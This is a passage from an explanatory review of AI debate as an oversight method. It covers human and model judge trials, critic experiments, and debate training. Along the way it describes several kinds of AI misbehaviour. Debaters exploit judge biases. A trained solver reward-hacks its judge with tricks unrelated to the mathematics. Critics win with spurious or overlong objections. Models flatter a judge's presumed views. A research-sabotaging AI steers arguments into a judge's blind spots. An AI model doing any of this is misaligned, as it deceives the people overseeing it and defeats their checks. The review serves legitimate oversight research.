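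Even the advice to use independent evidence has this problem. Forty papers that all analyse the same survey should not count as forty independent pieces of evidence, and Bob won't discover the overlap by checking whether each paper is sound. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately say whether the pieces are independent, and leave the question open.

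## Experiments with human judges on questions with known answers

Starting in 2022, other researchers measured how often judges were right in debates on questions with known answers. They changed the rules less than Barnes and Christiano had, and their debates were much simpler than the protocols in the previous section. The judge read everything both sides wrote, then picked one of two answers.

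The first four of these trials took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People usually answer correctly when they have time to read the whole story, but often don't when they have to skim it. For example, in a question about an alien ship's main concern, the right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the tempting wrong answer is delivering them to bounty hunters.

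### Short debates that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story themselves. In different rounds they saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

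The quotations helped a little, but the arguments did not. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

The workers also seemed to count quotations, which is a crude form of line-by-line judging. Each extra quotation made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten extra words of argument added about 1 point. Arguments for true answers were no longer than arguments for false ones, so length did not indicate which answer was true.

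In that trial, neither writer had answered the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose better judges, keeping the 16 most accurate of 32 freelancers, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, and were paid in a way that made abstaining worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure.

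| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were 75% sure, the arguments again made almost no difference.

Parrish and colleagues then read a sample of the arguments and noticed that how evenly the two sides were matched depended on the question. When one answer was plainly false, the writer defending it had to mislead or lie and was at a strong disadvantage. The sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Because an interpretation depends on the whole story, overall-case judging may matter most for these questions, and short debates seemed least suited to them.

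### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues suspected that the earlier judges had learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, so they showed their own judges only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Researchers call it *information asymmetry* when debaters can see material, such as a source text, that the judge cannot. This set-up imitates an expert who knows more than the judge, but not one who reasons better.

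The debates could also last as long as the judge wanted, so a debater who lied always had to expect another reply. The 19 people who took turns debating and judging included 12 students from New York University's debate team. For comparison, GPT-4 played the debaters or the consultant in some sessions. The table shows how often judges were right, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
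|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

The gap between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy format until June, by which time the group of participants had changed somewhat.

Debate had little room to improve judges' accuracy with GPT-4, because GPT-4 consultants rarely deceived them. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. But GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

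Judges in human debates also had a better sense of how much they knew. On average, their final confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in consultancies. But when they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for every extra round. A judge who said 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so consultancy judges did worse on average than if they had said 50–50 at the start.

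A few months later, debates between AI models also worked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made debaters more persuasive by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using a model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. In the final test, 21 trained human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

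| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, without the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the comparison is rough. Letting people question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy, which surprised the researchers. People also tended to be underconfident. In debates without questioning, judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and covered about two-thirds of the questions.

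Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were, with a model as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the true answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. In a smaller test of debate, human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were weaker models.

These trials did not compare debate with simply trusting the AI. In Khan and colleagues' trial, a model judge that could read the stories was right 92.5% of the time, so anyone who accepted its answers would have done better than the people who judged debates. Debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether the model is trustworthy, but its advantage here was over an adviser the researchers had told to lie half the time.

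### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams reviewed the debates that ended in a wrong verdict to find the causes. Some wrong verdicts had more than one cause.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in a debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
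| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Story only implied the right answer | 4% | 14% |

The first column is based on only about 25 wrong verdicts, so a difference of a few points is not meaningful. In both trials, though, the most common problem was the honest debater's choice of evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater often failed to quote a sentence from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim.

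Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A few judges changed their minds and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could challenge their reason for changing.

In consultancies, judges usually erred because they could not get the dishonest adviser to reveal the evidence against the wrong answer. This accounted for 52% of the errors in Michael and colleagues' trial and 74% in Khan and colleagues'. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether the adviser is hiding it or none exists.

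Michael and colleagues asked their judges only to find the right answer, not to punish lies as Irving and colleagues had proposed. The judges still developed a habit of deciding strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This is an extreme form of point-by-point judging, since one exchange decides the debate. It makes sense if debaters rarely need to lie to defend the correct answer, but those defending it sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed likely to help.

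### What the quotations did

Judges in both trials could see which quotations were genuine. In Khan and colleagues' version, software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. Without such a check, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who had never read the real story could not tell.

Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered, again with a model judge. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. When they could quote but not argue, accuracy was much higher than when they did both, because arguments gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. This fits the first trial by Parrish and colleagues, in which quotations helped people and adding arguments gave no further benefit. In these trials, much of the benefit of debate may have come from well-chosen evidence,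 and little from the arguments.

However, more evidence was not enough by itself to make judges more accurate. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. A consultant can defend a wrong answer with genuine quotations and leave out those that count against it. A debater can do the same, but then the opponent supplies the missing quotations. Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits worked similarly.

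Quotations also make it hard to tell whether the judges followed the individual exchanges or the overall case. During the preparatory rounds, 13 of 16 judges told Khan and colleagues that they relied mostly on quotations. Suppose one sentence in the story names the alien ship's masters. The debater who quotes it wins the exchange about who they are, and the same sentence makes that debater's account fit the story better. A judge who went point by point and a judge who weighed the overall case would therefore both vote for that debater.

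Michael and colleagues tried to avoid questions like this by keeping only those that careful readers said needed more than a sentence or two of context. Even so, the average human debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, or roughly 1,000 characters. Judges who had seen so little could compare each side's account with all the evidence only by trusting what the debaters told them about the rest. Michael and colleagues list knowledge drawn from many examples, such as an expert's trained intuition, as an unsolved problem for debate, because a few quotations may not convey it.

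### Judges who already have an opinion

People rarely have a view about an obscure science-fiction story before a debate starts, but they often do on public questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates, with access to relevant sources, and one assigned side in 448 consultancies.

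| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

The study reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics. Both groups gained 7 points from debate, but consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 40% still had it at the end.

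Judges' confidence was also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but still not reliable. The study measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

The study ran the same test with model judges. Models that imitated the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate. Models without such personas were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. The study also tested climate claims, but only with model judges.

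Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They divided 507 people among five conditions, and each person read one debate or consultancy. About half the people in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments and had no hidden text to quote from, unlike the debaters in the story trials.

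Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about the question they had to answer (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because the debate group started well below 50%, and people who are partly guessing would tend to score closer to 50% on a second attempt even if they had learned nothing. The final 9-point difference between the groups could also be due to chance, with roughly 100 people in each.

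Two other conditions provide a useful check because people in them read a debate before discussing it with others. Both groups started near 50% accuracy. Before the discussion began, accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and 4 in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Together with the 7-point gain in the COVID-19 trial, these results suggest that debate helps people with prior opinions, but by less than 16 points.

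The models in Carro and colleagues' study usually gained little accuracy from debate. Without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The debate probably gave the larger models few facts they didn't already have. That can't explain Gemma's fall, and Carro and colleagues suggest that small models are worse at evaluating a stronger model's arguments.

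### Does a corrected belief carry over?

One condition in the same study comes closest of any trial to separating the two ways of judging. People read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, the debate might be about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research, and the later question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues had told each debater to keep to one general position, in this case that supersonic aircraft either had or had not been in service.

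Someone who has the better overall account can answer the question about the accident, because an aircraft that had passengers in the 1970s could have been carrying them in 2000. Remembering only who won the exchange about policy in the 1970s is not enough to answer it.

Accuracy was 50.6% beforehand and 58.4% afterwards. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, since 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% accuracy of people who answered the question under debate. But the result is also compatible with no benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the starting accuracy. The difference between the two conditions could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

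Even a clear gain would leave some doubt about how people had judged. A debater could state the general position as a point in the debate, and a line-by-line judge who thought one side had won that point could apply it to the next question. To rule this out, the debaters would have to leave the general position unstated, so that judges could reach it only by putting the separate points together.

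### Several judges instead of one

If judges make different mistakes, combining their verdicts should cancel out some of those mistakes. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgments on each question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether pooling corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

Carro and colleagues formed voting groups from people who had already read debates. A simple majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, while a vote weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%. The figures after the debate are close to what combining independent votes would produce, since a majority of three judges who each have an independent 58% chance of being right is right about 62% of the time.

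Discussing the debate did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. People who discussed it with two AI models, each assigned to one answer, improved from 54% to 57%, which could be chance.

Discussion sometimes made model judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some copies true beliefs about the topic and others false ones, and let them confer. Models in the minority changed their answers far more often than models in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

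Wrong positions seemed to sway judges in these panels more than right ones did. A minority judge with true beliefs gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while one with false beliefs adopted it 18% of the time. But the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the judges' confidence, and the copies with false beliefs may simply have held them more firmly. In panels that mixed different models and personas, judges moved towards the right answer more often than away from it. Carro and colleagues did not find that wrong positions swayed people more.

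### Arguments designed to exploit bias

All these debaters were trying to persuade, but nobody had told them to exploit particular weaknesses in the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested what happens when debaters exploit such weaknesses. The researchers produced 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit one of four biases: favouring longer arguments, giving too much weight to what comes first, being impressed by jargon, or overlooking faulty logic. The correct side used this style in half of the 64 debates, and the incorrect side used it in the other half. A total of 369 people each judged one debate.

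On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval: 3 to 14). If people would otherwise have split evenly, that side would win about 59% of the time. The separate estimates for the four biases ranged from 7 to 11 points. None was statistically significant alone, and the study found no evidence that one style worked better than another.

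The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, and they rewrote the rest, so the debates were not typical examples of each style. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected arguments and may not apply to long or jargon-filled arguments in general. This is still the relevant figure if training also selects for arguments that win.

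People who correctly identified the side using the manipulation chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the trick may have protected them against it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Holyoak and Simon's students also adjusted their views of the evidence to match the verdict they favoured.

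This study's finding about speaking order has a similar weakness. Within each story, the same side always spoke first. The true side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect how hard those stories were.

If about as many people heard the true side first as heard it second, overall accuracy was about 52%, close to guessing. The study had no condition without debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped. Among the 242 people who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those judges may have weighed the evidence better, or solving the puzzles may have depended on a physical clue, in which case a judge only had to get that one point right.

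### When people already know the AI's answer

People often see an AI's answer before they check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied whether this makes the answer harder to judge. In their main trial, which was not a debate, they gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

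The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, people without them 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. After doing their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. Domain experts looked at the lists of suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A failed search of that kind has a Bayes factor close to 1, but people treated it as support, much as tournament judges treat a dropped argument as true.

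In a smaller preliminary trial that did include debate, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half of them also read a short argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the work, points out that unaided people were right only slightly more than half the time on such questions. Talking to the model helped people a great deal, but they would have done at least as well by accepting its answer.

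Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which people using any scalable oversight method had done better than open consultancy with a leading AI model. None of the human trials described here compared a full debate of several rounds with that kind of consultancy.

### The experiment that is missing

These trials cannot show whether judges followed the exchanges or the overall case, because the researchers never deliberately tested debates in which the two favored different sides. In most of the debates, the side with the better evidence probably also won more of the exchanges, so both ways of judging would have led to the same verdict.

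Michael and colleagues released their debates along with the probabilities that judges gave after each round, and these records could provide a first test. Other people could read each exchange by itself, without knowing the verdict, and say who won it. If judges' probabilities moved toward the winner of each exchange even when the evidence as a whole pointed the other way, that would suggest they were judging point by point. Outside readers are necessary because a judge's own account of who won each exchange may shift to fit the verdict.

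A proper test would vary the number of exchanges won independently of the total weight of the evidence. This requires evidence with known weights, which researchers don't have for real stories or real viruses but could invent. Suppose two potteries, A and B, make similar pots, and the researchers decide how common each feature is at each pottery. A chipped rim might appear on 60% of A's pots and 40% of B's, which makes it 1.5-to-1 evidence for A. A blue spot might appear on 5% of A's pots and 50% of B's, which makes it 10-to-1 evidence for B. The researchers pick a pottery at random, generate a pot using that pottery's feature rates, and have two debaters argue about which pottery it came from.

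They could change the tally without changing the weight by adding exchanges about features that are equally common at both potteries. A debater might win three arguments about the shape of the handle, all with a Bayes factor of 1. They could change the weight without changing the tally by making one feature much rarer at one of the potteries. The two ways of judging would then predict these verdicts:

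| | Evidence favours A | Evidence favours B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins more exchanges | Both choose A | Line-by-line chooses A, overall-case chooses B |
| B wins more exchanges | Line-by-line chooses B, overall-case chooses A | Both choose B |

Only cases where the overall evidence and the count of exchanges favor different answers can show which one a judge follows. A pot whose features matched the ten-point debate, with eight weak ones for A and two strong ones for B, would come from B about 80% of the time. Over many such pots, a judge who correctly weighed all the evidence would be right about 80% of the time, compared with about 20% for a judge who counted exchanges.

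The experiment would need two versions. In the first, judges would see how common each feature was, which would test whether they use the weights when they have them. In the second, they would have to learn the weights from the debaters, who would have an incentive to exaggerate. A judge who did well in the first version and badly in the second would be willing to weigh the whole case but unable to learn from a debate how much weight each point deserved.

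Pots are easier to study than crimes or pandemics partly because they don't come with a story. Pennington and Hastie's jurors relied on their knowledge of how people behave, which a table of frequencies can't reproduce. Researchers could partly make up for this by giving some judges the evidence as a connected account of how the pot was made and others the same evidence as a list of features in random order. Each piece of evidence would have the same weight in both versions, so any difference in the verdicts would come from the story.

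## Model judges and debate used in training

Anyone running the pottery experiment thousands of times would probably use AI models as judges, because they are quick and cheap. Carro and colleagues (2026) collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. Elasky and colleagues estimate that one debate about a programming problem costs about six cents, including the verdict. Training debaters takes more verdicts than people could realistically supply. Researchers can also choose a judge weaker than the debaters, to imitate people supervising a very capable system.

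However, model judges differ from people in important ways. They may already know the answer, in which case debate adds little. If they resemble the debaters, they may also share the debaters' blind spots. They don't always agree with each other, either. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) had a jury of models judge 60 debates, using criteria that counted dropped arguments as conceded, as American tournaments do. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of cases, and the study did not rely on the jury's decisions.

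In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on questions about mathematics, coding, logic and images as well as stories. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate improved on the judge's unaided accuracy mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without a hidden text, debate helped little, and it could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

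Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve came from a test of logical reasoning, and the judge itself made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to take this into account. The other 12 came from a test of general knowledge. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. A judge that can't tell who won an exchange will struggle whether it follows the overall case or the point-by-point exchanges.

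### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied a simpler kind of debate, in which no debater has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong. A *proposer* answers a question and argues for the answer, and a *critic* says whether it is right. Both then speak twice, and a weaker model, acting as judge, decides whether to accept the answer. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic has no hidden text to quote. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic.

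The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a transformation, and the proposer has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which the judge was wrong.

| Debaters and judge | Wrong answers accepted: consultancy → debate | Right answers rejected: consultancy → debate |
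|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

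Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone, and if the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. With only five pairings, it is hard to know whether both are necessary.

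The gpt-oss judge checked less when it had a critic. Among its correct verdicts, it worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% with one. Another model labelled these transcripts, and nobody has checked its labels against a person's. In one debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero, which should have decided the debate. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

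In one successful case, the critic helped the judge find an error it had otherwise missed. The program had to build a tree from a given number of points so that a certain total had the required value. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked and accepted the program. The critic argued that the program allowed totals that were too small to be possible. The judge then made up a test with three points, for which the smallest possible total is 5, and found that the program reported building a tree with a total of 3.

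Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the opening critique gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. When a second consultant defending its own answer took the critic's place, one judge did no better than with a single consultant, and another did significantly worse.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also shrank, from 14 points to about 3, when Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger 122B model. These figures are from their main score, which averages how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers. The 122B judge scored higher than the 35B judge without the critic and about the same with it. If the debaters are the most capable models available, there is no stronger model to use as the judge.

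The answer key can be wrong too. In an earlier trial on another set of programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 30%, when it saw only the answer, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks. The instructions for one task were to count both the first and last dates in a range, which gives ten days for 1 to 10 January, but the test's answer was nine. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

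### Why judges accept wrong answers

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' study erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. This mistake made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of judge and format.

In nearly all of the wrong acceptances on the puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and then checked whether the proposer had applied it correctly. In one case, the proposer said that the answer was made of four copies of the original grid, some of them flipped. The judge confirmed this row by row, using rows that the proposer had listed. It never looked at a worked example in the puzzle that contradicted the rule, and 165 squares in the answer were wrong.

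This resembles the story model of how jurors decide. When the proposer explained its reasoning, Opus 4.5 judged puzzle answers more accurately overall but was easier to fool. It wrongly rejected 21% of the puzzle answers when it saw only the answer, and 2.5% when it also saw the explanation. Wrong acceptances rose from 16% to 27.7%.

Overall-case judging is not entirely to blame for this, because an overall-case judge should compare an account with all the evidence, and this judge used only the evidence that the proposer had selected. But judges may often make this mistake, because an account that organises the evidence also influences where they look. The critic was useful because it prompted the judge to look elsewhere.

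On the programming problems, the weaker judges mostly repeated the proposer's claims as if they had checked them. But in at least two-thirds of the wrong rejections that the reviewing model examined, the judge had made a mistaken argument of its own, as a judge sometimes will when it looks hard for a fault in every answer. In one case, the proposer and critic agreed that a correct program worked, but the judge said that one line would corrupt a list, even though the line above it prevented this.

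### Speaking order and arguing against one's own beliefs

Debate also relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, pointed out that a model assigned the wrong answer may believe it and so not be lying. They therefore used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and first tested what each of four models believed. They asked every question five times, reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which all the models were consistent. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

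When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in all but one of the match-ups, much as judges of British Parliamentary debates tend to favour the team that speaks last. But in the trial with detective stories, people were right more often when the true side went first. Researchers can avoid these order effects by having both models write at the same time and showing the judge the arguments in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 study.

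The debaters won debates more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. A judge who scored each argument separately might therefore have preferred the side the debater didn't believe.

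Different models judged the debates and the single arguments, so the difference in results may come from the judges rather than the format. It is also unclear whether sincere debaters won because they were sincere. On a given question, Haiku chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If Haiku shared the debaters' opinions, which is plausible for models with similar training, it would have favoured sincere debaters just because it agreed with them.

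Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a debater, then let the debater choose a side. They wrote the descriptions so that the judge would probably disagree with the debater. Although the models had no training in debate, they often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed likely to hold. They switched much less often when they had no description.

### Training debaters to win

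In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to win debates about the QuALITY stories. Each debater was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Quanta Magazine reported that the training made non-expert judges better at recognising the truth. The aim was to produce better debates, but later work has examined whether debate can produce a better model, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

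The main obstacle is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing what they were meant to encourage. When a judge gives the rewards, this is called judge hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.) The judge did not change during training, so the model being trained had plenty of time to find its weaknesses.

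In the debate version, one copy of the model solves a problem and another writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 points and the critic gets 0.25. Both roles' scores are used to train the same model. In the comparison version, the judge reads the solution without a critique. A third model was trained with an answer key to show roughly how well a perfect judge would do.

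| What decided the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the answer key. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. It had learned to influence the judge with text unrelated to mathematics, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained one such trick. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because someone training a model on questions without known answers could not see when accuracy had started to fall and so would not know when to stop.

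However, this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. A limit of up to 150 words was enough, but it also keeps an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

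Even with the limit, the critic remained biased toward objecting, and late in training it rarely conceded. In some versions, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. It objected both to real gaps in the reasoning and to trivial points about the wording of the question. If a critic objects to every solution, its decision to object has a Bayes factor of 1, so the judge can learn only from the content of the objection.

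Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, but the critic improved slowly. In a separate test, it had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so lack of knowledge was probably not the main problem. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts changed too rarely or were too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them.

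A rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the judge had no private reasoning and a 50-word limit on its verdicts. Accuracy then held up best when this weaker judge saw a solution, critique and rebuttal, and worst when it saw only a solution. The critic often made up errors, and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

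Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues restricted how much it could reason. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the two studies also used different models and training methods. It is too early to say that debate training generally prevents judge hacking.

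### What an oversight scheme asks of its judge

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four premises.

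1. **Training has made the system good at debate.** This could fail if the system avoids trying certain strategies during training, so that training never gets a chance to reward them. The sketch therefore needs some guarantee that the system explores enough. In the mathematics experiment, both players seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, well short of what the answer key achieved.

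2. **A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.** This is where the judge matters most. Obfuscated arguments are one threat to it, and judge hacking is another. The critic that won by writing at length was very good at debate in the sense that training measures.

3. **The system stays honest once it is in use.** The company would keep training it on the work it does, so the judge has to remain reliable as the work changes.

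4. **The company can tolerate some mistakes.** A companion post, also called *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explains that the sketch covers internal use of a system that is not extremely superhuman. A few false results among thousands might be acceptable there. A single mistake could be too many for a system that controlled something dangerous.

The fourth premise makes the second easier to meet, since "mostly honest" can be enough. But mistakes are much more dangerous if a debater can choose when they happen. In a February talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots.

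Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of claims. A liar whose argument ends in a dispute over a random claim wins 5% of the time. But if the liar knows the judge's weaknesses and can present the argument in 20 ways, each ending in a different claim, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of those claims is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This assumes that the claims are unrelated and that the opponent can't redirect the debate, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Still, a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the judge will resist a trained debater.

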